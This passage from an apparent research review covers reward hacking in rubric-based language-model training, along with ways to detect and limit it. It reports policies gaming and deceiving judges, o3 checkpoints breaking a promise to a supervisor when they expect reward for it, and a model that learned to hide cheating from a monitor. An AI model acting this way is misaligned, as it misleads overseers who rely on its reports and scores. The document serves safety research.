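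Liu and colleagues found that policies' scores from the reference judge kept rising only when the judges used to train them had learned from the reference judge's reasoning, and that judges trained on longer reasoning produced policies with higher scores. They take this to mean that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning matters. But the higher scores could also arise because a judge that imitates the reference judge's reasoning probably copies its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to exploit one judge also learns to exploit the other. The experiment can't show that reasoning makes a judge a better source of rewards, because the policies the reference judge scored highest were not good policies.

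### Planting a known bias in the judge

In ordinary training, a judge has many small biases at once and nobody knows when a policy starts to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by adding a bias on purpose. Their system, called CHERRL, computes the reward as

$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

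where the clean reward is an ordinary rubric score from 0 to 1, and b is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers can then follow the policy's clean reward and its use of the feature separately. They used four features: particular words, warm closing phrases, self-praise and a rigid three-part format. They tried each one on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench, always with Qwen3-4B as the policy and Qwen3.5-27B as both judges.

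The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings, where the total reward rose while the clean reward levelled off or fell. In the other two (warm closings in instruction following and the three-part format in health), the policy never adopted the feature. Wang and colleagues suggest these features were too rare in the policy's answers to those prompts. Group-relative training can reinforce a feature only if at least one answer in the group contains it.

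The team defined the start of exploitation as the first step where the bonus added about 0.1 to the average reward and the feature appeared in roughly a fifth of the top-scoring answers. They tried 12 versions of these thresholds and took the most common result. The definition doesn't require the clean reward to fall, so it marks when the policy adopts the feature, not when quality declines.

| Dataset | Feature rewarded | Start of exploitation (step) | Odds ratio |
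|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Health | Warm closing | 68 | 1.02 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |

The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature is associated with good answers early in training. If 20% of successful answers and a third of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the odds of self-praise are 1 to 4 and 1 to 2, so the ratio is 0.5. Wang and colleagues argue that a policy finds a bias sooner when the feature is already more common in good answers, because training reinforces the feature along with whatever made those answers good.

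The six main runs broadly fit this idea, but the follow-up runs, which changed the bonus to 0.3 and to 1.0, do not. In those runs, the words feature in health had a lower odds ratio than the format feature in instruction following, yet the policy exploited it roughly 190 steps sooner. The follow-up runs also show that larger bonuses speed up discovery. In health, the policy began exploiting the words feature at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, at step 91 with 0.5 and at step 70 with 1.0.

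How fast a feature spreads after that seems to depend on how easily the policy can produce it. When asked for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the words, closings and self-praise at least 95% of the time, but the format only 66% of the time. The first three then spread through the policy's answers, gaining at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of top-scoring answers, whatever the size of the bonus.

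Gaming also damaged the policies' abilities. The table shows IFBench scores for the policies trained on instructions and HealthBench scores for those trained on health questions. IFBench tests whether answers obey checkable instructions.

| Training | IFBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| No planted bias | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for three-part format | 27.3 | – |
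| Bonus for warm closing | – | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Of the features, self-praise took longest to appear and did the most harm, leaving both policies worse than the untrained model. Arena-Hard scores did not show the harm to the instruction-following policy, which scored 10.5 with the self-praise bonus, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3, although its IFBench score had fallen by eight points.

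A bonus worth half of the rubric score is likely to be much larger and more consistent than most natural biases, so the steps at which exploitation began don't indicate when it would begin in ordinary training. The experiments do show that a single consistent bias is enough to cause gaming, and that the same rubric and judge produced a better policy without that bias.

### When the reference is another model

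Almost all of these studies measure true quality with a language model. Mahmoud and colleagues used three models, and Wang and colleagues used a clean reward from Qwen3.5-27B. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), which compares ways of using judges in training, graded its policies with gpt-oss-120B, the same judge that Liu and colleagues' policies learned to deceive. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes its reference judge as a stronger model but "not ground truth".

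*Rubric Dropout* also offers a partial defence of using an imperfect reference judge. If the reference judge is always too generous or too strict by the same amount, that bias can't make its scores diverge from the training judge's over the course of training. Growing divergence between the two is therefore reasonable evidence of gaming. The lack of divergence is much weaker evidence of real improvement, as Liu and colleagues' study shows.

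The choice of reference judge may also determine which kind of training judge appears better. In two studies, the policies that did best had trained with the judges that most resembled the reference. Raychev and colleagues' policies did better when trained with judges that gave only a verdict, as their reference judge did. Liu and colleagues used a reference judge that reasoned, and found that training with reasoning judges worked better.

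Comparisons with human judgment help, but they cover few of the relevant cases. The experts who checked Mahmoud and colleagues' panel marked answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not answers from a policy trained for hundreds of steps to satisfy a judge. In CHERRL, two of the researchers checked the clean reward at 24 sampled points in training, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. In Liu and colleagues' study, the training judge, the reference judge and a public benchmark all gave the deceptive policy high scores, and the researchers found the deception by reading its answers.

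## Detecting and limiting gaming during training

The training reward usually keeps rising while a policy games it, so a developer needs another measurement to tell gaming from progress. That measurement can come from a second judge, the policy's own probabilities, or an experiment that changes the information the policy has about its grader.

### Comparing two judges

*Rubric Dropout* used two judges to mark the same answers against the same rubrics every 20 training steps. One was GPT-4o-mini, which also supplied the training reward. The other was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from a different company that is less likely to share GPT-4o-mini's weaknesses. The test prompts came from benchmarks outside the training data, with 1,000 from HealthBench-Hard for medicine and 368 from ResearchQA for science.

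When the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on medical rubrics, the scores from the training judge and the reference judge both rose at first. The reference judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 points to 44.

A constant bias in the reference judge only shifts its whole curve up or down, so it can't produce this pattern, but a bias that changes with the answers can. If the judge takes off two points for every extra thousand characters, and answers grow from 2,000 characters to 6,000, its score falls by eight points even if quality stays the same. A changing bias can also hide a real fall in quality, as it did when Liu and colleagues' policies learned to deceive their reference judge.

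A gap that widens while both scores rise is weaker evidence of gaming. If answers really improve and the training judge's score rises by 20 points while a stricter reference judge's score rises by 10, the gap grows by 10 points without any gaming. The developer should therefore look for a fall in the reference score, then read answers from before and after its peak to see what changed. In *Rubric Dropout*, the late answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and all the late science answers reached the length limit.

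Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost 20 to 25 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, but the check uses it on few answers. If a run grades 1,000 answers per step, checking 300 answers every 25 steps at 20 times the price adds about 24% to the cost of judging.

### A check that uses only the policy

Mahmoud and colleagues needed three frontier models as judges to calculate their exploitation rate, so they also devised a judge-free measure called the self-internalization gap. It compares how the policy writes with and without access to the rubric.

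For each of 300 prompts, the researchers put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers. They then calculate how probable the policy finds each of those answers with the rubric and without it. If $\ell(y)$ is the average log-probability per token of an answer $y$, the gap is

$$\Delta = \operatorname{average}\big[\ell_{\text{without rubric}}(y)-\ell_{\text{with rubric}}(y)\big]$$

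The gap is normally negative, because the policy had the rubric when it wrote the answers. If the averages are −0.75 without the rubric and −0.60 with it, the gap is −0.15, and a typical token is about 14% less likely without the rubric. As the policy learns to write answers that meet the rubric without being given it, the gap moves towards zero.

Across the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the reference score was between 0.91 and 0.97. These correlations are limited evidence, since any two curves that rise and then level off together will correlate strongly. The timing of the peaks is more useful. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the reference score's peak, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the end. With the weak judge, a developer could therefore have used the gap, but not the reward, to tell when to stop training.

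Each check still requires 3,000 sampled answers, which the policy has to process twice, but no payments to an outside judge. Its main weakness is that it can't detect faults in the rubric. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end, even though judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers.

### Whether a model acts on beliefs about its grader

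A model that aims to do what users ask and one that aims to satisfy its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI) distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on those beliefs.

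The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python), while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. Both copies then write code, and the measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader prefers } f,\ \text{leadership opposes it}) - \text{rate}(\text{leadership prefers } f,\ \text{grader opposes it})$$

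where $f$ is the feature, here list comprehensions, and the rate is how often the model uses it. If 70% of one copy's programs use comprehensions and 30% of the other's do, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour.

The grader's and users' preferences need to conflict because a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that users like it too. The researchers conveyed these preferences through training documents because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in its prompt as a test.

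They applied the method to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the grader gap tended to grow during training, while comparisons that didn't involve the grader changed little. In a further test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

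| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on whether it expected honesty to be rewarded. The extra training also made both versions of the early checkpoint break the promise much less often, probably because the documents drew attention to honesty. The difference between the two columns is therefore more informative than either rate.

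To validate its measure, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested it on models that Redwood Research had trained to game rewards. The gap for gpt-oss-120b rose from 33 points to 86. It changed far less for Kimi K2.5, which the paper says matches Redwood's view that this model had absorbed the gaming less deeply.

These results come from intermediate checkpoints and mostly from coding, so they don't show that the released o3 behaved this way. Reward-seeking also differs from gaming. A model can skip difficult tests out of habit, without any beliefs about a grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave well when it thinks good behaviour earns reward. This makes every other check less reliable, since a reward-seeking model may do well on a test only because it expects the test to be graded.

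### Stopping early and staying close

The simplest countermeasure is to stop training when the reference score peaks and keep that version of the policy. In the untreated 8B runs in *Rubric Dropout*, the best reference scores were 31.2 in medicine and 67.5 in science, compared with averages of 28.2 and 50.4 over steps 400 to 600. The only added work is checking the reference score during training. Using the same prompts to choose the peak and to measure it slightly overstates the benefit.

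Stopping early can't help if quality falls from the start. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this on medical answers by Qwen3-4B, using two scores from HealthBench. Coverage measures how well an answer meets the criteria written for its conversation. Appropriateness measures whether the answer makes the right decision for the user, such as clearly stating an emergency referral, using separate criteria from physicians that were held out of training. With an ordinary weighted-sum rubric as the reward, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps. Coverage, the score most papers report, was higher at the end of training than before it.

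A KL penalty didn't solve the problem either. With a penalty weight of 0.04, appropriateness recovered, but coverage and answer length also returned almost to the untrained model's levels. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty works much like stopping training early.

### More judges and better judges

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of the mistakes. Suppose three reward models score a gamed answer 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5. The average is 0.6 and the lowest score is 0.4, so with either method an answer that fools only one model gets a much lower reward. Researchers tried several such ensembles around 2024. A related method averages the networks' weights instead of their scores.

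Ensembles have proved less effective than researchers first hoped. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* summarises the evidence, from Eisenstein and colleagues in 2024, as showing that ensembles reduce gaming without eliminating it. Averaging can't remove an error that all the models learned from the same data, and each extra model adds to the cost of training. For rubric judges, a larger panel may add little accuracy. Mahmoud and colleagues found that three frontier models together agreed with human experts no better than the best of them did alone.

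A stronger judge gives less false credit, as those researchers' training runs showed, but the developer pays for it on every answer.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tests a way to make a weak judge more effective. A second model, the critic, argues against the policy's answer before the judge decides, so the judge doesn't have to find every error alone. The researchers trained a policy comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. Without a critic, the policy quickly learned to exploit the judge. With debate, the judge stayed accurate throughout training and the policy reached a higher peak accuracy, which the paper reports as 45% of the performance gap recovered. Debate also requires training the critic, which may learn to fool the judge if it isn't constrained. Mathematics has answer keys, so the result is less certain for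 tasks where nobody can establish which answer is correct.

### Changing how criteria add up

Rubrics often reward extra material more than they punish faults. One remedy is to add criteria for faults. *AdvancedIF* used such criteria successfully against self-praise, but Li and colleagues' policy did worse on HealthBench with penalties than without them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* examines how rubric points are added up, since a few easy points can make up for missing the most important one.

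Its method, ProRubric, sorts a prompt's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a task. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. In the bicarbonate example, one group, worth 12 of the 14 points, might combine the safe dose, the reason for it and a ban on giving the full deficit. The working would be worth the other 2. An answer that showed the working and obeyed the ban, but gave no dose, would earn 6 points if each criterion were scored separately and 2 under ProRubric.

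The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with several versions of the reward, three times each.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Original criteria, in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |
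| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Every change to how the criteria were combined helped, while shorter answers and new weights made little difference. The simplest of these changes, asking the judge for one overall mark, worked as well as ProRubric in medicine. In science, the overall mark recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. The failure clauses contributed 2.3 points in medicine, which is small compared with the variation between runs.

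Even ProRubric recovered only 38% of the lost appropriateness, partly because it still adds up scores across groups of criteria, so the policy can raise its reward by writing more. The policy's answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's. A single all-or-nothing group would prevent the policy from offsetting a failed group with points from others, but with that design about two thirds of the sampled sets of answers received identical rewards, which provide no training signal in group-relative training.

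The paper also describes a test that needs no training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale.

| Edit | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

Paraphrasing the answers changed either reward by about one point, so the weighted sum barely changed when the answers lost the key advice. A developer who saw those numbers could have predicted the failure before paying for a training run.

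### Improving the rubric before and during training

Optimisation makes the highest-scoring answers much more common, so errors in ranking those answers do the most damage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive this in *Chasing the Tail* for a policy trained with a KL penalty of weight β. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where r is the answer's reward, and rescales. If rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the top tenth of answers ends up with 63% of the probability and the bottom half with less than 1%. The KL divergence from the original policy is then only 1.3 nats.

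Their method therefore refines the rubric to tell excellent answers from very good ones. It scores a pool of answers written by strong models, takes the top two, and asks a language model what distinguishes them. The distinction becomes a new or sharper criterion, and the process repeats. The policy never trains on these answers directly, because that could teach it the strong models' superficial habits.

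Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on medical questions using rubrics at different stages of refinement. They measured the trained models' win rates against Qwen3-8B, a stronger model built on the same base.

| Rubric | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Refined with one pair of better answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
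| Refined with four such pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Refined with four pairs from varied models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

In longer runs, policies trained on the first rubric peaked early and declined rapidly. The most refined rubrics delayed the decline until late in training but didn't prevent it. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, so that differences in preference between two models wouldn't affect the comparison. The gains might therefore be smaller under another judge. The refined rubrics were designed to rank pairs of strong answers, but they still did so correctly only 48% of the time, up from 40%, with ties counted as errors.

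Comparing good answers may not reveal how a bad one could earn full marks. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) search for such bad answers before training starts. An attacker model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. If a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

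For the bicarbonate question, a criterion might ask for "about 150 milliequivalents" without mentioning time. An attacker could exploit this by recommending giving that dose over four minutes. The repaired criterion would specify four hours.

Rubrics written directly from the prompt picked the better of two answers 70.1% of the time on average across nine test sets. The *Chasing the Tail* method reached 74.0% and RubricArmor 77.1%. When the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out the attack, accuracy was 71.7%, probably because some of the repairs addressed problems that no real answer had. The average rubric on one benchmark grew only from 4.4 criteria to 4.7, so the improvement didn't come simply from adding criteria.

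Policies trained with RubricArmor's rubrics did best on 13 of 15 measures across three policies. The two exceptions were ordinary win rates, where *Chasing the Tail* was slightly ahead until the benchmarks corrected for length and style. This suggests that RubricArmor's policies pad their answers less, but Yang and colleagues didn't track a reference score during training, so the evidence on gaming is indirect. The method needs many model calls for each prompt, although it only has to make them once, and the judge that confirms defects can add its own mistakes to the rubric.

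A rubric written before training can't cover everything a policy will learn to do. Online rubrics address this by adding criteria during training, for example by comparing pairs of answers and turning the differences into criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues suggested this approach as a next step but didn't test it. Online rubrics require extra model calls throughout the run, and the developer still needs a fixed rubric or judge to measure progress.

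### Dropping criteria at random

A policy can exploit a criterion more easily if that criterion counts toward the reward at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* therefore removes a random part of each prompt's rubric at every step, always keeping at least three criteria, and calculates the reward from the rest. The judge still scores every criterion in one call, so the method requires no extra judging and takes about one line of code. Evaluation uses all the criteria.

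In a given step, all answers to one prompt must be scored with the same criteria left out. Suppose two identical answers to the bicarbonate question give the safe dose (weight 5) and the working (2), omit the reason (3), and avoid the fault of giving the full deficit (4). If the criterion for the reason is left out for one answer, it earns 11 of 11 points, or 1.0. If the criterion for the dose is left out for the other, it earns 6 of 9, or 0.67. Group-relative training would then reinforce one answer and discourage the other, although they are the same. Leaving out the same criteria also means that all the scores have the same divisor, so its value doesn't matter because standardising cancels it.

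Dropout may discourage shortcuts because it makes advantages on only a few criteria unreliable. For example, one answer might lead its group by 5 points on a single criterion, while another leads by 1 point on each of five criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 2.5 points. The first lead is either 5 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2.5, while the second has a standard deviation of 1.1. The noisier advantage should be harder to learn from. The researchers present this as an intuition, and their experiments don't establish that it explains the results.

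They trained policies of three sizes in medicine and science. These are the results in science for the 8-billion-parameter policy.

| Criteria dropped | Peak reference score | Average, steps 400–600 | Fall from peak by step 600 | Average gap between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 21.5 | 37.2 |
| About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 18.0 | 29.9 |
| About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 16.4 | 29.5 |

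Dropping about half the criteria raised the late average by seven points, but the reference score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. The advantage over the untreated run persisted when the runs were extended to two passes through the data. In-domain rewards stayed close to those of the untreated policy, so dropout didn't work simply by slowing training.

Stopping training early would have helped more than dropout. Without dropout, the policy peaked at 67.5, ten points above the late average with dropout. For a developer who can find the peak, dropout raises the peak score by 2.3 points in science and 0.3 in medicine. Dropout is more useful to a developer who can't afford a reference judge or doesn't trust one to identify when to stop.

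The late gains in medicine were also smaller, at two points for the largest policy. At 1.7 billion parameters, dropping half the medical criteria did not change the late average. Chance could account for some of these results, since nearly every setting had only one run. The researchers ran 50% dropout twice only on a 4-billion-parameter medical policy, and the late averages were 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout.

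Among the fractions tried in medicine, dropping 50% of the criteria worked best. Dropping 60% was slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered the task. POW3R, which gives more weight to the criteria on which answers differ most, lowered the late average from 28.2 to 27.0.

Random dropping is less effective when a rubric's criteria overlap. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together. Its averages late in training were 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout's, but the largest gain came from the medical policy that the researchers had trained twice. In the earlier pair of runs, block dropout was 1.1 points worse.

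### Why penalties can teach concealment

Developers can also change the reward directly, which researchers call reward shaping. They usually use a monitor, a program or model that looks for gaming, and subtract a penalty from the reward for any answer it flags. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) had judges rate suspicion from 0 to 10 and had to set a separate threshold for each judge and task, because judges use different parts of the scale.

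A penalty lowers the reward only for gaming that the monitor catches. If the monitor consistently misses one kind of gaming, training pushes the policy towards that kind.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with Qwen3-8B and arithmetic puzzles. The model had to return a solution and the test that checked it, and earned the reward if the solution passed. It could cheat by writing a test that anything would pass, by removing the rule that each number be used once, or by changing the puzzle. The monitor caught only the first kind of cheating. When training penalized the cheating the monitor caught, the model stopped using such tests entirely but learned to remove the rule in about 26% of attempts, so a developer relying on the monitor would have wrongly concluded that the cheating had ended.

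An alternative, GRAFT, leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor to control which parameters each answer updates. It adds two sets of new parameters to the model. Unflagged answers update both sets, while flagged answers update only the second, which the developer deletes after training. Because a flag doesn't lower the reward, the model isn't rewarded for evading the monitor.

In up to 38% of attempts during training, the model cheated by using tests that anything would pass. Deleting the second set reduced cheating of every kind almost to zero. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, the model then solved about 16 percentage points more than it had before training. Without the separate updates, cheating remained at about 22% after the deletion. The undetected kinds of cheating probably never spread because the model was already earning full reward from the detected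 kind.

GRAFT has substantial limits. It often does worse on the intended task than a penalty does, because useful skills can end up in the deleted parameters. If the model starts cheating on every attempt, there are no honest answers to reinforce. Deletion may not remove other kinds of cheating if what the second set of parameters learns from detected cheating doesn't carry over to them. The method works best with some training on a separate task that the model can't cheat on. Without this training, performance fell almost to zero in two of six small test environments, although the training made no significant difference on the puzzles.

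Ward and colleagues chose tasks on which penalties were known to fail, and their monitors were simple programs with deliberate blind spots. Their results therefore don't show how often penalties lead to concealment in practice, or how well GRAFT would work with a language model as the monitor. A developer with several monitors can use some for penalties and others for GRAFT.

### A checklist in order of cost

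A developer can generally work down the list, though the exact order depends on the size of the training run and the price of the judge.

1. Read the highest-scoring answers at every checkpoint, and track their length and repeated phrases.
2. Before training, edit some answers to remove key advice or add padding, and check that the reward falls.
3. If the reward comes from a rubric, try one overall mark in place of a sum, or drop 30–50% of the criteria at each step. Neither requires more judging.
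4. Track the self-internalization gap, and investigate when it stops closing.
5. Have a stronger judge from another family mark answers to held-out prompts every 20 to 25 steps. Save each checkpoint, and go back to the best one if the reference score falls.
6. Attack and repair the rubrics before training, starting with the prompts where a bad answer could do the most harm.
7. Use a stronger judge for the training reward itself if the two judges disagree often.
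8. Have experts compare answers from several checkpoints without seeing the rewards, especially when no stronger judge exists.
9. If the policy seems to be avoiding a monitor, stop penalising what that monitor flags and consider GRAFT. Measuring reward-seeking belongs at this level too, since it means training two extra copies of every checkpoint tested.
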